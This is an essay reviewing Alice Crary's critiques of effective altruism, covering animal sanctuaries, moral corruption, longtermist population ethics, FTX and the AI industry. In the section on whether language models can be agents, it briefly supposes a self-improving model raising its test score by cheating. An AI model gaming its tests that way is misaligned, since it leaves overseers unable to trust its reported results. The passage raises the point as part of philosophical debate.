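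The chapters on sanctuaries discuss work whose value is harder to calculate. Krista Hiddema defends spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a pig kept as a companion animal. Animal Charity Evaluators estimates that a Turkish charity it recommends improves conditions for about three hens per dollar, so the same money might have helped 1.8 million hens. The book's editors object to such comparisons. They complain that EA-minded funders will pay for sanctuary care only if it also does good elsewhere, for instance by inspiring visitors to support other charities, and that this treats care as merely a means to other ends.

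Chappell replies that a funder who ignores the indirect benefits abandons a larger number of suffering animals. He is probably right about the funder, but Hiddema's situation was different. Someone who has taken in a pig and lived with her has made a commitment to her that a stranger deciding where to donate has not, much as Singer had obligations to his mother. That commitment may make it right to pay the vet.

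In Oxford Public Philosophy's *A Review of ‘The Good it Promises, The Harm it Does’*, Wyatt Radzin, then an Oxford undergraduate, thinks the sanctuary chapters weaken the appeal of "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", the view that people may trade off animals' welfare but must respect each human being as an end. The chapters introduce readers to Esther, and to Fred, a feral goat who freed other animals, as individuals with friends and goals of their own. Radzin's position is close to Crary's. The hens in the sheds are also individuals, although nobody has written a chapter about any of them.

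Radzin also gives a good example of how a measurable success might mislead. When Burger King starts selling a meat-free burger, the sales are easy to count. But a family with one vegetarian child can now eat there instead of at a restaurant with more vegetarian food, so the rest of the family may eat beef when they would otherwise have eaten pasta. A trial could test this if it recorded what everyone at the table ordered.

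### How other reviewers received the book

Chappell finds little of value in the rest of the collection. He thinks it is the book one would expect if EA were doing everything right, because activists who lose funding to more effective charities would complain. But activists would also complain if EA had wrongly taken their funding, so the complaints are poor evidence either way. Chappell adds that the contributors never weigh their losses against the gains to animals.

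Chappell also mistakenly accused Matthew Halteman, a contributor, of ignoring opposing arguments. He quoted Halteman as saying that it is wrong to invest tens of millions of dollars in speculative technology while neglecting injustices that do damage now. Halteman pointed out that his sentence began "One might object that" and that he had discussed the interests of future disadvantaged communities just before it. Chappell apologised, retracted the criticism and eventually removed the passage. Another commenter, Ben West, replied that Halteman spends several paragraphs supporting the objection, so a reader could reasonably take it as his view. Halteman then admitted that he was a little confused himself about what his essay was trying to do. He had hoped to show that EA and grassroots groups could help each other.

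Weltman, who judged the book as a teacher, thinks that many of its objections are important but that the contributors hardly engage with EA's philosophers. Gabriel's "Effective Altruism and Its Critics", for example, anticipates several of the objections, but the book never mentions it. This criticism applies less to Crary, who sets out some replies to the institutional critique in her chapter before rejecting them.

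Francione criticizes the contributors from the opposite side. He thinks people should abolish all use of animals and that they owe it to animals, at a minimum, to be vegan. By that standard, most of the contributors either want to reform animal use or fail to say that they reject it, and their main complaint is that funders chose other reformers. This criticism is unfair to the contributors who want to shut down factory farms altogether. Still, it exposes a gap in Crary's count of the 2019 ratings. She objects that most of the recommended groups seek reform, but she does not ask how many of the neglected groups seek anything else.

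### Moral corruption

Crary's most serious accusation is that EA is "a textbook case of moral corruption". She takes the idea from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who applied it to climate change. He describes a corruption "that targets our ways of talking and thinking" and so keeps people from seeing a problem properly. It tends to affect people who face an urgent problem caused by institutions they take part in, when a clear-sighted response would demand great sacrifices from them. They may succumb to it in good faith, so Crary is not accusing effective altruists of lying or taking bribes.

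In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary starts from the claim that factory farming is a product of capitalism and makes sense only as a way to protect and increase meat companies' profits. Factory farming torments animals, pollutes poor neighbourhoods, breeds infections that resist antibiotics and endangers slaughterhouse workers. She then argues that the wealth of rich countries depends on an economy that treats animals, nature and the care work of women and poor people as free resources.

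Crary says effective altruists rarely ask how their donors became so rich. The movement has encouraged people to earn to give, and Singer has called Bill Gates and Warren Buffett "the greatest effective altruists in human history". Crary concludes that EA owes its success largely to its willingness to work within the institutions that cause the suffering, and owes little to the merits of its moral theory.

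The first step is too simple, because private profit cannot be the whole explanation for factory farming. The Soviet Union built huge poultry factories that had no shareholders. Crary could instead make the weaker claim that profit sustains the industry where EA's donors live, which is enough for the rest of her argument.

Chappell disputes a related inference in the collection's introduction, which is that EA supports some of the social structures that cause suffering, "thereby undermining" its efforts to do the most good. He replies that someone may do the most good by supporting such a structure, because even the best institutions, such as democracy, cause some suffering, and a bad one may be too costly or risky to replace. He also sees no inconsistency in trying to make the economy more equal while encouraging today's billionaires to spend their money well. In the debate, Singer asked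 how anyone would overthrow global capitalism and what they would put in its place. Crary had answered that people need to acknowledge the injustices behind the present distribution of wealth to avoid repeating them. That may be true, but it does not identify a replacement for capitalism.

Chappell's reply defeats the inference in the introduction. It does not fully answer the charge of corruption, because EA could do a great deal of good and still avoid questions that would embarrass its donors. Crary concedes that the welfare reforms may work. Her charge gives people a reason to distrust EA's judgement about which problems matter, as they might distrust a doctor whose research a drug company funds, but they would still have to check whether that judgement is wrong.

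Chappell answers that the critics' motives are also open to suspicion, since denouncing EA gives moral cover to people who would rather not give their money away, and wealthy academics have reasons to prefer a morality that rewards saying the right things. Both suspicions are plausible, but neither shows which side is right about hens.

Animal advocacy is also an unlikely place to find this kind of corruption. Dustin Moskovitz, one of EA's largest donors, made his fortune at Facebook, so he loses little when campaigners raise the cost of producing eggs. Crary's charge would be stronger if she could show that effective altruists go easy on the industries that made their donors rich.

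## Longtermism and the AI industry

Effective altruists compare charities by how much good they do per dollar, and they can include future people in the comparison. Suppose ten billion people live in each century for the next ten million years, which makes 10¹⁵ future people. A project that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million then saves a billion lives in expectation (10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁹). *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) estimates that bed nets save a life for about $4,000, so saving a billion lives with nets would cost about $4 trillion.

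Their estimates of the number of future people range from 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds settle the Milky Way. They conclude that what matters most about people's actions today is their effect on the far future. This view is strong longtermism, which treats protecting the long-term future as the top moral priority, while weak longtermism treats it as one priority among others.

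The calculation assumes that adding a happy person to the world makes it better. Many people think it makes the world neither better nor worse, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. If they are right, only the roughly eight billion people alive today count, and a millionth of them is 8,000. The project would still do more good per dollar than bed nets if it cost less than $32 million, but it would no longer be vastly better than everything else a donor could do.

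### Whether the sum means anything

Crary takes no side on whether adding happy people is a moral gain or morally neutral. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she argues that this abstract question is incoherent, so calculations that depend on the answer are empty. Population ethics, the study of how to value populations of different sizes, involves judging lives from no particular standpoint, and she thinks nobody can work out right action that way. She calls its puzzles "self-inflicted injuries" and wants philosophers to show that they rest on a mistake instead of trying to solve them.

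Crary's approach differs from that of Kieran Setiya, though she takes the phrase "moral math" from his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Setiya argues within population ethics that longtermists overestimate how bad extinction would be. Crary thinks his critique is one of the best, but objects that he treats longtermism only as a set of ideas and overlooks its effects on the world.

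Chappell argues that neutrality implies that utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and that a good enough party for people now alive could make up for the loss of everyone after them. This does not refute Crary, who never asserts neutrality, but it leaves her with the question of whether it would be bad if we were the last generation, which most people can answer. She could say yes because people want their children to have full lives and want their languages and unfinished work to outlast them. Those reasons do not become a thousand times stronger if the future is a thousand times longer, so she could care about extinction without adding up the value of all future lives.

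Some of the puzzles are harder to dissolve. A minister might have to choose between two climate policies, one leading to eight billion comfortable people in 2200 and the other to eleven billion who are slightly less comfortable. As Greaves and MacAskill point out, climate policy also changes who is born, so hardly anyone in 2200 could complain that the other policy would have been better for them. The minister would still have to choose even if she cared deeply about justice and knew the history of every affected country.

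Not all of longtermism depends on rejecting neutrality, either. Greaves and MacAskill observe that a badly designed superintelligent AI might leave a huge population alive under a bad regime. Preventing that would improve the lives of people who will exist anyway, which is good on almost every view of population ethics. Chappell adds that someone can give extra weight to people who already exist and still think that additional happy lives have some value. Crary's objection to the extinction calculation therefore doesn't refute these other reasons for concern.

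### Thorstad's different objection

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that more happy lives make the world better, but disputes the numbers used to calculate the value of reducing existential risk. He argues that saving humanity from one disaster does not secure the next ten million years, because other disasters may follow.

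Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, close to what many longtermists estimate for this one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one (1 ÷ 0.2). At 10 billion people per century, that is 50 billion people, so cutting this century's risk by one in a million saves 50,000 lives in expectation rather than a billion. If the risk is 1% per century, the same cut saves a million. Oddly, the more dangerous someone thinks the world will remain, the less good they should expect the project to do.

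Longtermists can recover most of the billion by assuming that the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. In a 2025 podcast episode, *#18 David Thorstad*, Thorstad told Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert that he thinks this assumption lacks the kind of evidence he admires in EA's work on poverty. Crary's objection would matter even if every estimate were right, but Thorstad's is more useful to a funder who already accepts the calculation, because it identifies which assumption to check.

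Singer also doubts that humanity is at a uniquely important moment. He argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything to improve the future, and does good even if the moment is an ordinary one. Crary's composite critique leads her to reject this position too, because she thinks EA's detached method cannot recognise unjust institutions, whether their victims live now or later.

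### Terrible means and the two longtermisms

If cutting existential risk by a millionth is worth a billion lives, then killing a million people to achieve it would seem justified, because the benefit is a thousand times the loss. Crary argues that longtermist reasoning would excuse "almost any means". She credits Émile Torres, an intellectual historian and one of longtermism's most vocal critics, with drawing attention to this. She grants that many longtermists oppose violence but says they offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against it.

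Greaves and MacAskill limit their argument about what people ought to do to cases where no serious moral constraint stands in the way. They say good long-term results would not have justified the guillotine in revolutionary France, because constraints against atrocities are absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar benefit. In their view, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

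The first reason is better than the second, which depends on a decent alternative turning up. But they also hold that minor constraints give way when the stakes are high, and by their calculations the stakes are enormous. Someone who thinks a billion lives are at stake may not be the best judge of which constraints are minor. The constraints also don't protect people whom a donor merely neglects. A foundation that moves its money from bed nets to AI research violates no constraint, though some children will die as a result.

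A weak longtermist need not approve of that move. *Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism*, a reply posted on the EA Forum after the debate with Singer, argues this on the grounds that the weak view requires only doing much more to make the future go well. Crary says in a note that her argument applies to both versions. She observes that MacAskill defends the weak version in his popular book and the strong one in scholarly work, which might suggest that the weak version is meant to attract readers. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) likewise notes that the book openly aims to build a movement.

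That is a reason to read the movement's public statements carefully, but it doesn't justify treating the two views as one, because the weak view doesn't depend on the calculation. Someone can think that governments should prepare for pandemics for her grandchildren's sake without multiplying anything by 10¹⁵. Even within strong longtermism, Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* distinguishes the minimal form that the standard arguments support from a more expansive one. Crary wants "a just and livable future" and says that social movements have long fought for one. This goal is close to weak longtermism, though her method differs.

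### Climate, race and donors

Crary next objects that Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill play down climate change because it probably will not kill everyone. Ord wrote that thirteen degrees of warming would be an unprecedented global calamity but not an existential catastrophe. She describes MacAskill as guessing that some people would survive fifteen degrees. His quoted claim in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Climate Change* (2022) is stronger, since his "best guess" was that global agriculture would still be possible.

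Neither man calls such warming harmless. MacAskill describes the damage to poor tropical countries as a "colossal injustice". Crary acknowledges this in a note, but complains that he treats it as something that may happen later and sets aside the question of how to respond. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report on the website for his book *What We Owe the Future*, accepts that many poorer countries may end up worse off than they are today, so nobody can dismiss future damage by assuming that everyone will be richer by then.

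Crary's objection to ranking rogue AI above environmental damage is stronger. Ord thinks environmental damage is more likely to lead to extinction indirectly, by causing political instability that raises the risk of other disasters. She asks why that should make it less urgent than rogue AI. A longtermist could answer that climate change already receives far more money, so an extra dollar does less there. That is a reason to give the next dollar elsewhere, but it doesn't make the suffering less important. Crary also complains that Ord and MacAskill consider only remedies that leave the economy as it is. MacAskill does write that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, but she calls this "empty rhetoric" because he goes on to recommend donations to effective charities.

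Crary finds a racist strain in longtermism because climate change falls hardest on racialised and Indigenous people, whose suffering longtermists rank below extinction. The ranking doesn't depend on who suffers, so this shows an unequal effect more clearly than a racist principle. Her better evidence is Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, in which he argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary replies that he has not disavowed the reasoning. Anyone who values saving lives mainly for the effects on the far future can count every life equally and still rank saving some lives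 far above saving others. Weak longtermism doesn't have this problem, because it lets a donor save a child for the child's own sake.

Crary ends the essay by arguing that longtermism lets billionaires see themselves as "world saviours" and spares them questions about where their money came from. This argument extends her charge of moral corruption. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of the movement's largest funders, declared bankruptcy in November 2022. In 2012, MacAskill had advised its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to earn to give, and he later advised FTX's charitable Future Fund. The fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the collapse.

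Crary calls Bankman-Fried's suspected fraud "a sideshow to the main event". Even if every dollar had been earned honestly, wealthy donors would still decide what counts as good with little public accountability, and would still profit from the system that she thinks endangers the future. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on the claim that one criminal can discredit a philosophy. But she also sets aside the episode most relevant to her worry about terrible means. MacAskill said at the time that effective altruists had stressed honesty for years, and that Bankman-Fried must have ignored them if he misused customers' money. Nobody can be sure how far longtermist reasoning influenced him. Still, a constraint in a philosophy paper only works if people choose to follow it, and a commenter on the Forum reply objects that bad conduct by longtermists is no longer a hypothetical worry.

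After FTX collapsed, Crary was one of many critics of effective altruism, and their aims differed. In the Current Affairs interview *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres agreed with Crary that EA ignores colonialism and capitalism but found something to praise in its original spirit. The philosopher Leif Wenar, whom Crary cited in the debate with Singer, collected cases in which aid that effective altruists support had done harm. A charity could answer Wenar by showing that its programmes do more good than harm, but Crary would still object to effective altruism's method.

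### Where longtermism came from

In 2023 Crary called longtermism an outgrowth of EA. In her Delft talk of April 2026, she said instead that longtermism came first and grew out of transhumanism, the project of using technology to transcend human limits. Nick Bostrom joined a transhumanist email list as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argued that settling space is so valuable that reducing risks to it should come before everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement took the name.

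Other sources support much of this account. Mollie Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, describes the same development and quotes a 2002 appeal in which Yudkowsky's institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. According to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, the Centre for Effective Altruism shared offices with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2012. Thorstad also thinks longtermism came partly from transhumanism.

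But longtermism also has an older philosophical source. In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the last two was much greater than the difference between the first two. Gleiberman notes that in 1973 J. J. C. Smart was already calling it "temporally parochial" to discount future generations. Crary's claim that EA itself stemmed from discussions about AI is weaker still. She infers that Ord "would have been aware" of Yudkowsky's ideas because he was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. But Singer's argument about the drowning child is enough to explain a pledge to give to the poor.

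### AI as philanthropy

Crary's main criticism in Delft was that longtermism makes the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) look like a gift to humanity. AGI is AI that matches human ability in all or most domains. She quoted Elon Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." If AGI will produce an immense number of happy digital minds, its energy use and harm to workers can seem trivial by comparison.

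However, longtermism is a poor argument for racing to build AI. Bostrom calculated that a one-second delay in settling space could mean the loss of more than 10²⁹ potential lives, yet he concluded that people should concentrate on safety. In a future lasting a billion years, a ten-year pause loses about one part in a hundred million, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh the loss. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop altogether. Crary knows this, and describes him as the extreme of a "doomer" camp that worries about AGI but mostly still wants to build it. An executive can easily invoke the glorious future longtermists describe and leave out the argument for a pause, so Crary's charge fits the industry's use of longtermism better than it fits the theory's implications.

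She also argued that AI safety addresses only the existential risk of "a theoretical rogue AGI" and pushes aside AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased algorithms, lost privacy and exploited workers. Thorstad partly agreed, telling Pierson and Gibert that lobbying about existential risk had produced a backlash against all AI regulation, so governments failed to deal with deepfake pornography and fraud. Pierson replied that there seemed to be plenty of jobs and attention for the other risks of AI.

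MacAskill's memo *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* makes Crary's distinction between the two fields less clear. In addition to traditional AI safety, he wants effective altruists to work on AI-driven persuasion, concentration of power and the preservation of democracy. He says these areas are highly neglected, which supports Crary's account of the movement's priorities until then.

Longtermists have also worked on AI systems that already exist. *Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism* quotes a list of their achievements that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for controlling what a model produces, which many people consider the breakthrough behind ChatGPT. The list also includes getting companies such as OpenAI to have their models tested for dangerous behaviour before release. Crary could fairly reply that neither achievement helps exploited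 workers. A commenter on the post thinks one could as easily argue that EA helped to start the AI arms race.

### Whether language models can be agents

Crary doubts that AI companies are close to AGI. She argued in Delft that a model would need agency to set off explosive progress by improving itself. She defines agency as the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. She saw no reason to expect agency from systems that work by tracking how often expressions occur together.

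Engineers who call a model "agentic" usually mean that it can carry out a long task without help. By late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a model may still lack agency in Crary's sense, just as a sleepwalker might walk to the kitchen without deciding to go.

Much self-improvement seems to need only the engineers' kind. A model could propose a change to its training code, run the experiment, keep the change if a test score rises, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, which didn't require the ability to ask whether it should. This works as long as the test measures the right thing. Once a model can raise its score by cheating, someone has to ask whether to believe the result, which is closer to what Crary means. People can do that for a while, or a model might learn to check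 results well without any inner stepping back.

If Crary is wrong about agency, AI safety becomes more urgent. But her moral argument still holds, because the arrival of AGI would not by itself excuse the harm done in building it.

### Democracy and two remedies

In Delft, Crary was most concerned with what AI does to democracy. She argued that people lose skills when they hand their thinking to machines, and that institutions lose knowledge when software replaces the staff who used to make decisions. Her example was the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, which she said had introduced systems that displaced expertise. The example mixes the effects of AI with those of a political decision to cut staff. Her underlying point comes from her view that people gain moral knowledge by meeting others who see things differently and so noticing what they have missed. A benefits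 claimant who argues with an official may change the official's mind about what the rules do to people, but has no chance to do so when the refusal is automated.

Crary proposed two remedies. One is to keep private money from distorting journalism, politics and education. The other is to protect universities, especially the humanities and social sciences, as places that study society with more than abstract and quantitative methods. The second will not achieve much without the first, since Bostrom's institute was part of Oxford and, by her own account, transhumanism became respectable philosophy there.
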